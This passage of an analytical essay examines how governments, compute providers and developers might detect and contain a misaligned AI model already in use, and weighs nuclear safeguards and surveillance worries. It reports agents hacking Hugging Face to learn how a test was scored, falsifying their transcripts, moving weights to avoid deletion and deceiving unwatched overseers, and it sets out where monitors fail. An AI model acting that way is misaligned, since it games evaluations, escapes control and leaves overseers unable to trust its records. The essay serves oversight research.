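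Some of the technology is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its network. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and to take weeks or months to deploy.

Nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the filter that would remove hidden signals from network traffic. Exact recomputation is difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. Cankaya's solution is to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips handled together. This has worked for a model with four billion parameters, but the software is not yet built for speed. The draft doesn't settle how to install the taps securely or how to power them. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing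 about the data might one day replace the sealed computers, but one such system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

### Six layers for the largest sites

Network taps are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They break the task into four claims that a government would have to verify:

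- The models and outputs that a developer declares came from the computations it describes.
- Those models and outputs have the required properties.
- The declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

Facility detection helps only with hidden data centres, and even there Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers.

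One layer is security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip does for confidential analysis. Manufacturers already include some of these features. This would give the most detailed record, but states may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips might need replacing. Besides taps, inspectors could use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a site does in total. They would re-run parts of the declared work on machines they trust and check whether the declared work adds up to the total. The remaining layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start these with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

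All this applies to sites that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller operations because checking them could intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and because methods based on sampling and estimates may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They see the limit as a protection against government overreach, but concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without running at large scale.

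Baker and colleagues think features inside the chips and network taps might still work for small operations, because both can record the code and data. Power meters probably wouldn't, because the power used by a single copy would be smaller than the margin of error. They also doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would be reliable when only a few people are involved, and a model running a copy of itself may have no human accomplices. Whistleblowers would be more useful at a developer, where staff may know about an incident that the company has not announced. OpenAI, for example, had not announced its agents' use of the German wiki.

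Chips with the right security features could also prevent some copies from running. A developer could encrypt its weights so that only those chips could decrypt them, so a thief couldn't run the encrypted file on an ordinary rented server. This would not work for open-weight models or for weights copied before encryption.

The six layers verify compliance with rules about things inspectors can measure, such as how much computing went into a model or how it scored on a test. Baker and colleagues point out that somebody must separately show that such a rule reduces the danger, which is difficult when nobody can measure a model's aims.

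### What compute providers know about their customers

Compute providers can examine their own accounts without a treaty. An identity check can obstruct a model that tries to rent chips without human help, and in tests models often failed at this point. The check is much less effective if a person opens the account or the model uses stolen credentials. Bollinger and colleagues write that customers can currently use commercial models under a pseudonym, so some providers may not ask for identification. Even a perfect check would identify only the customer, not the model running on the rented machines.

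The US rule of January 2026 that Alexander describes is about identifying the buyers of chips, an earlier stage than renting out machines. It does not place a general duty on cloud companies to verify everyone who rents a machine. It could help an investigator trace a batch of chips to its buyer, but a rogue copy could easily run on chips that had reached a legitimate owner long before.

Usage records can reveal much more. A provider that runs a model for its customers receives the full text of every request and could keep all of it. An agent writing 20 tokens a second produces only about 7 megabytes of text a day, so storing its output costs little. But some providers let business customers turn off all logging of inputs and outputs, and will delete older records on request. A provider that only rents out the machines has much less information.

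How long a provider keeps its records also matters. Cankaya notes that US federal civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels once had to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. In May 2026 the government replaced that rule with one based on risk. Seventy-two hours would have been barely enough for Hugging Face, which took two to four days to notice the agents on its systems, and too short for Anthropic, which found its incidents in transcripts up to 16 weeks old.

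Bills are another possible clue. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might write 5 million tokens a day, which would cost about $75, but the provider has thousands of honest customers who spend more.

A company using an agent may also lack the records needed to spot misbehaviour. Many companies buy software with an agent built in, and the seller may supply the same agent to hundreds of clients. Each client sees a filtered account of its own activity. If the agent misbehaved slightly at all of them, only the seller could spot the pattern, and Bollinger and colleagues say the seller has no obligation to disclose it. One specialist they interviewed thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share AI safety data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

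### What developers can monitor

A developer has too many records of its own model's inputs, outputs and reasoning for people to read, so it uses software, including other AI models, to search them. Anthropic's Clio, for example, analyses how customers use Claude and gives staff only high-level summaries. According to Cankaya, it catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has deliberately not connected it to automatic enforcement. Such a tool is well suited to finding many accounts doing the same thing, but it would probably have more trouble detecting a model that made one odd decision in a thousand ordinary conversations.

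Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. One rule that states might agree on, Cankaya writes, would require developers to keep their models' reasoning in a form that people can follow almost as it happens and that accurately reflects the models' goals and actions. Current models may not always cooperate with monitoring. Bollinger and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion, and deceived their overseers when the overseers seemed not to be monitoring them.

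Developers therefore need records that an agent can't edit, unlike the transcripts that some of OpenAI's agents falsified. Tools inside the operating system can record which files an agent opens and which programs it starts. Bollinger and colleagues describe these records as tamper-resistant. The records don't contain the agent's reasons, but investigators could compare them with what the agent claimed to have done.

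Somebody also has to read the records. In one test, researchers asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it invented a phone number instead of asking for the real one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs afterwards. Developers can assign AI reviewers to read logs sooner, but hidden instructions in the logs can manipulate these reviewers, and Cankaya lists the reviewers' robustness as an unsolved problem.

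All of this works only on the developer's own systems, so it can't reach a stolen copy or an open-weight model elsewhere.

### Looking for traces from outside

Outsiders see much less, but they don't need permission to look. A study by Bollinger and colleagues for Arcadia Impact, a British research organisation, lists 12 traces that a model outside human control might leave. It was published less than three weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The study rates each trace by how easily outsiders can monitor it and how much it would reveal. Only two rate high on both: conversations shared by users that show a model misbehaving, and work that goes far beyond the task. The most direct sign of a spreading copy would be unexpected outside connections or replication on new machines, but this is hard to monitor without legal access to private records.

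The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already collects conversations that people post publicly. Among more than 183,000 posted between October 2025 and March 2026, it identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, where a model appears to pursue hidden goals, or about one in 260. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, though part of the rise could reflect more people using agents and posting strange results. The incidents come from ordinary use, and none shows a model operating by itself outside human control.

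The specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about behaviour agreed that excessive thoroughness was a useful sign of an AI attacker, because human attackers usually do the minimum necessary. One interviewee said that an AI might disguise an entire program where a person might disguise only a single function. Another sign is great skill applied to a trivial target. The Hugging Face attack fits this quite well, since hundreds of agents broke into a company mainly to learn how a test's scorer worked. The interviewees thought timing was a weak sign, because a model could copy human working hours.

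Security staff often can't act on such signs. One interviewee said they don't record whether an attack involves AI, since that makes no difference to stopping it. Another had spent years on software meant to flag any unusual behaviour and said "we never really succeeded at that". Checking for known attacks using human-written descriptions has worked better. There were no confirmed cases of rogue AI to describe before July 2026, but Hugging Face's logs may now provide some.

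The study recommends watching for connections from agent programs to the known internet addresses of companies that run models. A cybersecurity director called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But vast numbers of ordinary programs make the same connections. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that volume alone proves nothing, and that an agent would stand out only through unusual scale or timing.

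It is also unclear who would do the watching. Bollinger and colleagues claim that none of their priority methods depends on help from security agencies or AI companies. But mostly only a network's operator can see its connections, and they compare this method to signals intelligence, the interception of communications. An independent researcher with public data would see very little.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the method. The model was running on OpenAI's own research systems, so it could reason without a connection from a customer to a provider. Hugging Face noticed the attack through general monitoring for intruders. That supports the advice of another interviewee, a software engineer, who thought it was futile to look for technical differences between agents and people and recommended treating agents as if they were human intruders.

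According to the study, an open-weight model that runs entirely on private hardware leaves almost no external traces. An outsider might find faulty code that the model has contributed to a public project, or a report from somebody who dealt with it. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Obeying unsafe requests is a misuse problem, but the number of downloads suggests that many models may be running where nobody else can see them.

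To cover this case, Bollinger and colleagues propose a database to which owners of private agents could contribute their security logs. They concede that malicious owners wouldn't take part. But the owner of a misaligned model may be honest and willing to let outsiders check the logs, so the database could work better against misalignment than against crime if enough owners joined.

Bollinger and colleagues describe their framework as exploratory and untested against real cases. They write that investigators can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone, and that the most revealing records are private. An interviewee said that people can detect an AI's behaviour but not its goals. A misaligned model that behaved well would therefore leave no evidence of its misalignment.

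### What happens after somebody notices?

A compute provider that finds a rogue model can stop the machines, close the account and cancel any credentials the model has used. It should also save the logs and the contents of the machines' memory, which may contain the only clues to where else the model has been. But saving this evidence takes time, during which the model may still be active. The model in the Hugging Face attack was identified from saved records.

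The provider also needs to know that the model is gone, and a technique in Cankaya's design could help. Inspectors fill all of a machine's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that still held a model's weights would not have room for all the data, so it would return some pieces late or wrongly. Cankaya estimates that, for a group of chips, the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the drives. Engineers have only begun to test the technique, and it would not show whether copies exist elsewhere.

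The provider can only warn other people about copies elsewhere, and there is no settled rule for when to do so. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that AI companies' safety frameworks lack a consistent approach to escalating risks and a clear threshold for an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if a model gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

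The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels that could fill part of this gap. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in live use, and level 3 covers several incidents that show the same pattern across different deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, people have lost the means of control. A provider might recognise level 2 from its own records, but it would need to compare records with other companies to discover that the problem had reached level 3.

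China has done some preparation for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, and China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

American officials might be short of information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, and a week later in the game they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants wanted entirely different responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI, so they prioritised identifying the attacker quickly. They also realised that the government would depend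 on the owners of the affected networks for information about the AI, and had no plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercises can't show how likely such an attack is. But allowing a week to identify the culprit was not pessimistic, because the same task took nine days in July 2026.

In a preliminary RAND paper, Vermeer examines three drastic ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a global shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI built to fight it. Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. These measures would be wildly disproportionate against one copy on a hundred rented chips. Shutting down the internet would also leave a copy on a private server running, although it could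 no longer reach anyone outside.

Governments have few worked-out options between closing one account and shutting down the internet. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that researchers have written much about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do after it happens. The paper proposes a framework that covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

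### Which instrument could reach which case?

The table compares the instruments across the four places where a misaligned model might run, assuming each instrument works as intended. The last row lists who could stop the model once it was found.

| Instrument | Developer's own machines | Commercial provider | Copy on rented or hijacked machines | Private hardware | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
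| Taps and recomputed samples | Finds unapproved models; approved ones pass unless their output looks suspicious | Same | Good chance at a site with taps | None without taps on the premises | Working draft |
| Security features in chips | Detailed record of activity | Same | Could block encrypted weights | No help with published weights | Partly in use; not secure enough for a treaty |
| Power meters | Large workloads only | Large workloads only | Too coarse | None | Needs research |
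| Whistleblowers and interviews | Useful if staff know of a problem | Some use | Little, if nobody is involved | Little | Possible now |
| Identity checks | None | Name of the customer | Obstacle to a model acting alone | None | In use, unevenly |
| Provider's records | Power use and traffic, if the developer rents its chips | Full text, where the provider keeps it | Payments and machine use | None | In use |
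| Developer's monitoring | Inputs, outputs and reasoning | Same, for its own models | None | None | In use |
| Traces visible from outside | Few, until the model attacks somebody | Shared conversations; connections to providers | Replication, with legal access to records | Almost none, until the model affects somebody | Largely untested |
| Who could stop the model | Developer | Provider or developer | Owner of those machines | Owner of the hardware |  |

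## Does nuclear nonproliferation show that mass surveillance is unnecessary?

The best evidence of a misaligned model on ordinary servers is often a record of what somebody did with a computer, such as a provider's logs or a customer's payments. Nuclear inspectors need few such records. They watch enrichment plants, reactors and stocks of uranium and plutonium, while intelligence agencies photograph the same places from orbit, and neither has much reason to monitor the general public. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this good track record when they compare limits on AI research to nuclear controls. Whether the comparison applies to a model that already exists depends on what the inspectors actually do.

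### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments keep their promises about nuclear material. Most countries without nuclear weapons accept these checks, called *safeguards*, on all the material in their peaceful nuclear programmes. According to the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors try to detect three things in those countries. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

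| What inspectors try to detect | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|
| Someone diverts declared material from a declared site | Someone copies a registered model's weights out of a known data centre |
| A declared site secretly produces material | A known data centre secretly trains a model |
| The country has material or activities it never declared | A hidden data centre, or an unregistered model on ordinary servers |

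Training a model corresponds to producing *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Both need a lot of money, scarce equipment and a place to house it.

For material that already exists, safeguards rely mainly on bookkeeping. At the end of each accounting period, the plant's operator takes stock, inspectors check the result, and both calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

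MUF = (P<sub>B</sub> + X − Y) − P<sub>E</sub>

P<sub>B</sub> is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and P<sub>E</sub> is the stock at the end. If the material consists of separate objects, such as fuel assemblies, the answer should be zero, and anything else needs investigating. Powders, liquids and gases never balance exactly because every measurement has some error. For a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an error of about 1%, or about 8 kg if the plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakes.

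Eight kilograms is also the *significant quantity* of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors therefore concentrate on large stocks and visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a weapon. The agency estimates that making finished bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

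Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, says a bomb can be made with less material than the significant quantity, though people often describe it as the minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded. The IAEA’s limit therefore partly reflects its budget, just as the draft AI treaty’s limit of 16 H100s partly reflects what governments could enforce.

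Finding undeclared sites is harder than inspecting declared ones. The IAEA strengthened its methods in the 1990s after learning that some countries under full safeguards had nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Since 1997 it has asked governments to sign an *additional protocol*, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. Of the 137 countries with both a full agreement and a protocol, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61 it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still checking for anything undeclared.

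The agency has had its own satellite imagery unit since 2001. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, considers satellite images very valuable but not a panacea. During the Cold War, Soviet concealment and a shortage of reliable sources on the ground left significant gaps in what American analysts knew. Pabian also describes mistakes, including a Syrian cotton textile factory suspected of being a uranium plant and the foundation of a round hotel in Iran suspected of being a reactor.

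Nuclear safeguards also cover the least in the countries where AI is concentrated. In the five countries that the main nuclear treaty recognises as nuclear powers, inspectors check only selected facilities that the government has offered, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Two of the five, the United States and China, control more than two-thirds of the computing power for advanced AI, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). An AI treaty on the nuclear model would have to begin with thorough inspections in two countries that have never accepted them for their whole nuclear industries.

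### Material that has already gone missing

A misaligned model in use is more like plutonium that somebody has already made. If a copy has left its developer, it is like plutonium that has gone missing. Nuclear safeguards are much weaker once material is missing, as Iran has shown since June 2025.

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were in the country's nuclear facilities almost daily. They knew that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. After the bombing, Iran stopped letting inspectors into those sites. JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* notes that inspectors are supposed to verify the stock every month. By 13 November 2026, seventeen months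 later, they still could not say where it was or what condition it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that someone had diverted some of it.

That does not mean anyone has. In April Grossi thought that most of it was probably still at Isfahan, one of the bombed sites (Israel National News, *IAEA chief*, 2026). But satellite images can't confirm this, even though the tunnels there are probably among the most closely photographed in the world. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) describes images of vehicles moving near the tunnels, where Iran stores its 60% uranium. Diplomats suspect that the tunnels also house an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Inspectors have never visited the plant, have not confirmed its exact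 location and can't tell whether it contains any material.

Governments have responded with demands for access, sanctions, a $20 million American reward for information, and war. None of these requires monitoring a whole population, because the search has one main suspect, the Iranian government, and few likely hiding places. By contrast, anyone who owns or rents about 14 suitable chips could have a copy of a large model.

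### Weights compared with plutonium

The accounting formula can detect stolen plutonium because the theft reduces the stock. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the formula would show no missing material. A developer could instead measure the data leaving the building, as Plan A's slow connections are meant to allow, but this is a way of guarding the weights and no longer helps once a copy is out.

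Small amounts also matter more with AI than with nuclear material. The IAEA lets governments request exemptions for gram quantities of fissile material in scientific instruments, because nobody could make a bomb from a few grams. Safeguards are unobtrusive largely because inspectors can ignore small users. Inspectors looking for an AI model could not ignore even one copy of its weights, because whoever has that copy has the whole model and can make more.

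There is also less time to act. Inspectors have the weeks or months it takes to turn most forms of nuclear material into bomb parts. The weights of Mistral Large 4 could be sent over the internet in under two and a half hours at one gigabit a second, then run without further processing. Inspectors can measure the radiation from nuclear material, often without opening its container, and can find traces of the material in samples from a site. Weights give off no radiation, and an encrypted file of them looks like any other encrypted file.

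The problem also has no clear end. The IAEA can stop safeguarding nuclear material once it has been used up or diluted until it is useless, but proof that a model was deleted from one machine would not show that no other copy exists.

All these difficulties would arise with any valuable file, but a model could also help hide itself. The *Safeguards Glossary* lists ways of hiding a diversion of nuclear material, such as interfering with cameras, falsifying records and replacing real fuel with dummies. In each case people hide the material, whereas a misaligned model could falsify the records about itself. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their transcripts during the July attack. The IAEA also relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments. Governments have trade, alliances and reputations to lose, but it is unclear what losses would deter a model.

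If the misaligned model is still in its developer's data centre, nothing has gone missing. Inspectors can measure how enriched a cylinder of uranium is, and the uranium will not behave differently after inspectors leave, but they have no comparable instrument for measuring a model's aims.

A stolen model is in one way easier for defenders to detect than stolen plutonium. Plutonium can stay in a vault for years without giving anyone a reason to look for it, and remain just as dangerous. A model can also sit on a disk, but it does no harm until it runs, and then it uses someone's chips and usually affects someone else's computers, which is how Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents. Detecting such effects requires looking at what computers are doing, however, and nuclear safeguards offer little guidance on that.

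### Three ways to apply the analogy

The fullest attempt to apply nuclear policy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. It proposes that rival countries deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, it adds three measures modelled on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

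**Chip security** would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, officials would check that the chips were still where they should be, and new firmware could let a chip calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. Chips could need regular electronic permission to keep working, connect only to approved chips, or be restricted to inference. Like Plan A's off-switch, these features could stop a model once somebody had found it, but they would not help find it. The lawful owner of rented chips would keep renewing the permission, and limiting connections might not stop a copy of the model, since 14 chips usually fit in two servers.

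**Information security** would protect the weights through background checks on staff, tighter limits on access to the files and better defences against hackers. For a misaligned model still inside its developer, this is the most useful of the three measures because it reduces the chance that a thief, a sympathetic employee or the model itself could send out a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to stop terrorists and insiders, because they think shutting out the most capable governments would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They accept that security can't recover weights a developer has already published, which they call "irreversibly proliferated". They therefore want countries to agree not to release models with expert-level skill in virology.

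**AI security** consists of safeguards on the models: training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking the identity of customers who want access to sensitive abilities. These can apply to an existing model as long as its developer or a commercial provider runs it. Most are meant to stop people with bad intentions from persuading a model to help them, though Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss controlling a model's own values. They admit that the usual method, penalising bad outputs and rewarding good ones, may change what a model does without changing what it values.

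The plan is designed for new models. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, perhaps by AI systems, to check whether a site is creating dangerous new models, partly so that rivals can spare data centres that only serve consumers. A misaligned model already in use could well be running in one of those. They also write that satellites can "easily" detect undeclared data centres, which overstates how easy it is to find sites much smaller than 10 MW.

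### Does the comparison mislead?

Some critics want to drop the nuclear comparison. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons: AI has uses almost everywhere, no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium, and AI becomes more valuable gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position.

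The objection about inputs is partly right. AI Frontiers concedes that very few companies can make the best chips, but expects China to catch up and points to large-scale smuggling. Chip controls are therefore leaky and perhaps temporary, though even leaky controls would slow a secret training project that needs 100,000 chips. The objection is hard to answer for finished models, because they are software and companies earn money by making them widely available.

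It is harder to choose a limit for AI because the danger comes in degrees. The IAEA can justify its 8 kg figure for plutonium, at least roughly, by how much a bomb needs. Nobody knows of a similar threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might create one, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Nuclear nonproliferation can avoid mass surveillance largely because most people never handle fissile material. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, from a limited number of plants, so inspectors can watch it closely while intruding on few lives. Avoiding mass surveillance would be harder if inspectors had to look for AI models in use. People use them in offices, hospitals and homes, so inspecting every place where a model runs would mean inspecting much of ordinary life.

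Klyman and Piliero add in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nuclear technology has a firm line between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. They overstate how firm the nuclear line is when they write that separating plutonium from used fuel has no peaceful purpose, since the IAEA's glossary describes a reactor fuel made partly from recycled plutonium. Their main point still holds, because the same AI model can help a chemist design a drug or a poison.

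They still accept part of the nuclear comparison, because governments that control advanced chips can influence who builds the strongest models. But they think that once such a model exists, stopping its misuse or spread will be "next to impossible". This is nearly the same as the distinction in the objection to facility detection, between influencing who builds a model and controlling it afterwards, and it comes from writers who are generally sceptical of the nuclear analogy.

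One nuclear precedent could help with models that already exist. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of *permissive action links*, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. Jason Matheny, a former White House official whom Klyman and Piliero quote, wants an equivalent for AI. Encrypting a model's weights so that they run only on approved chips would be a close equivalent.

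The other precedent is a duty to report losses. Iran's agreement with the IAEA requires it to file a special report on the whereabouts and condition of its nuclear material after an event such as an attack or an earthquake, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains. A similar rule could require developers to report promptly when weights leave their control or an agent breaks into someone else's systems. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the US government about the Medicare portal. The rule would not require monitoring the public, but it would depend on the developer noticing the loss and being willing to admit it. Iran, for example, had still not told the agency what had become of its uranium a year after the bombing.

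## Would watching running models be mass surveillance?

A developer can report only what it has noticed, and most ways of noticing a misaligned model in use rely on records of what people did with computers. People who argue about whether collecting such records threatens a free society are often talking about different records: defenders of chip rules mostly mean paperwork for factories, while their critics mean private conversations and home computers.

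### The case that chip rules are ordinary regulation

Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten makes the best case for the chip rules in Plan A. He says a rule can be bad in two ways. It can harm the people it applies to, as a cocaine ban deprives people who enjoy cocaine, and enforcing it can increase the government's power over everyone else, as the same ban led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. He takes "surveillance state" to be about enforcement, and sees no reason why extra paperwork for chip factories and cloud companies should lead to anything like drug raids.

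Alexander's model is the American system for controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. The factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. Doctors and patients put up with forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs $14 and most other people notice nothing. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how strictly it is regulated. A chip expert he consulted guessed a rise from the 20th to the 95th. Ordinary laptops would need no licence. A single H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper machine can't contain one.

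This argument is convincing when applied to building new models. Few companies make advanced chips or buy them in bulk, and an inspector who visits their buildings learns nothing about anyone's private life.

But the rules for medicines also cover use by individual people. An American pharmacy must enter each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Plan A's chip rules don't include the AI equivalent, which would be a register of who runs which model. This keeps the rules unobtrusive, but it also means they can't reveal a misaligned model on properly registered chips. Alexander says that new open-weight models would disappear because companies would stop training them, "not because anyone will check your computer to look for them". The lack of checks would also help a rogue copy on a private server stay undetected.

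Alexander also argues that people already live with closer surveillance than anything in the plan. Banks know whom their customers pay and report suspicious payments. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Canada, and OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen staff had reportedly debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided not to. Alexander's argument is a good reply to people who object to chip registers but not to bank reporting, though it doesn't answer critics who dislike both. The OpenAI case also shows that companies already read some conversations to judge their users, which is a different task from judging a model.

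### Why critics expect the rules to spread

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended monitoring large AI training runs against the charge that it meant global surveillance. One critic replied that watching data centres would stop working once people could train models over ordinary internet connections, and that governments would then turn to more invasive methods. The critic also doubted that a government would choose privacy-protecting equipment just because engineers had designed it. The critic's first prediction has not come true so far, since training on scattered machines remains far below frontier scale.

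The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes how such a spread could happen without anyone planning it. If the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling, inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but Toner says AI has. A task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Controls on a fixed level of ability therefore become more invasive and less effective each year.

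Toner is writing about terrorists and criminals, but her point about hardware applies to misaligned models too. A model's weights stay the same size, but memory gets cheaper, and anyone with access to the model can distil some of its abilities into a smaller one.

Plan A already allows for one extension to consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI causes an economic boom. He points out that a laptop owner would pay a tax at most, which is not surveillance. Owners of powerful home computers dislike the redesign more than the tax, because they don't want a chip that restricts which calculations they can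 do. The redesign also wouldn't address a model already in use, because a chip that can't train a large model might still run a small one, and old chips would keep working. To find models on private machines, a government would need a new power that isn't in Alexander's list of rules.

*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply by the plan's designers to another critic, concedes that the plan would increase government involvement in AI. It accepts that anyone who expects governments to use that involvement badly should count it as a real drawback, but defends permit trading as the least intrusive way to regulate.

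Both sides have some historical support. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this. But after terrorists began using dynamite, the FBI's surveillance grew, and the public accepted it. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes exceptional controls on AI to say in advance where they would stop, for example at banning open-weight models or at limiting researchers' travel. Alexander does answer this for private computers, though later governments might not respect his answer.

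### Could governments read what passes through the chips?

A more direct objection to Plan A concerns models in use and doesn't depend on any later extension of the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that the plan would put optical taps on nearly all the world's inference and make the text readable to governments. If most business, engineering and politics comes to depend on AI, those taps would reach most of what people do. It compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer. Alexander's list of chip rules doesn't mention taps on inference, so his defence may be right about every item on the list without answering this objection.

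The plan promises some privacy by favouring *zero data retention* for consumers, meaning that the company doesn't store what they type or what the model answers. But according to the critic, only fairly weak models could run this way, on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million H100-equivalents could run models with "probabilistic" zero retention, and up to 100 billion could run them without any zero retention. If companies used all three allowances in full, the completely private one would be a millionth of the total.

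A hundred thousand H100-equivalents could still generate text for nearly five million people at once, on the rough assumptions used earlier for Mistral Large 4. If each answer took a hundred times as much computing, as with models that reason at length, the number would fall below 50,000. The allowance might therefore cover casual chat but not most serious work.

The critic also objects that nothing would enforce the promise. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States or China from leaving the deal, but none to stop either from quietly dropping the privacy rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, accepts that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but says the same is true of the alternatives. He expects worse surveillance without the plan, because fewer companies in fewer countries would control the strongest models. He also says the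 plan would still work reasonably well without its ban on open-weight models and with far more private inference. If so, critics could negotiate changes to the parts they most dislike. Another participant in the discussion thinks governments would instead bargain to remove the privacy protections, since whoever carries out the plan has a reason to prefer it without them.

Some of the dispute is about how much would change. One commenter on the same essay points out that the US government could in theory already read conversations with closed models, and with open ones on large cloud services. Another replies that the government must currently order a company to hand over recorded conversations, and needs good reason to suspect wrongdoing. With a tap, no company would be able to refuse, and the government might not need a reason.

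In Cankaya's design, inspectors see only hashes, which protects the owner's secrets from a rival state. Users get much less protection from their own government, because the owner keeps the original traffic on site and a court could order the owner to hand it over. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification isn't really "trustless", as its supporters call it, because each side must still trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

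### When would only very close monitoring work?

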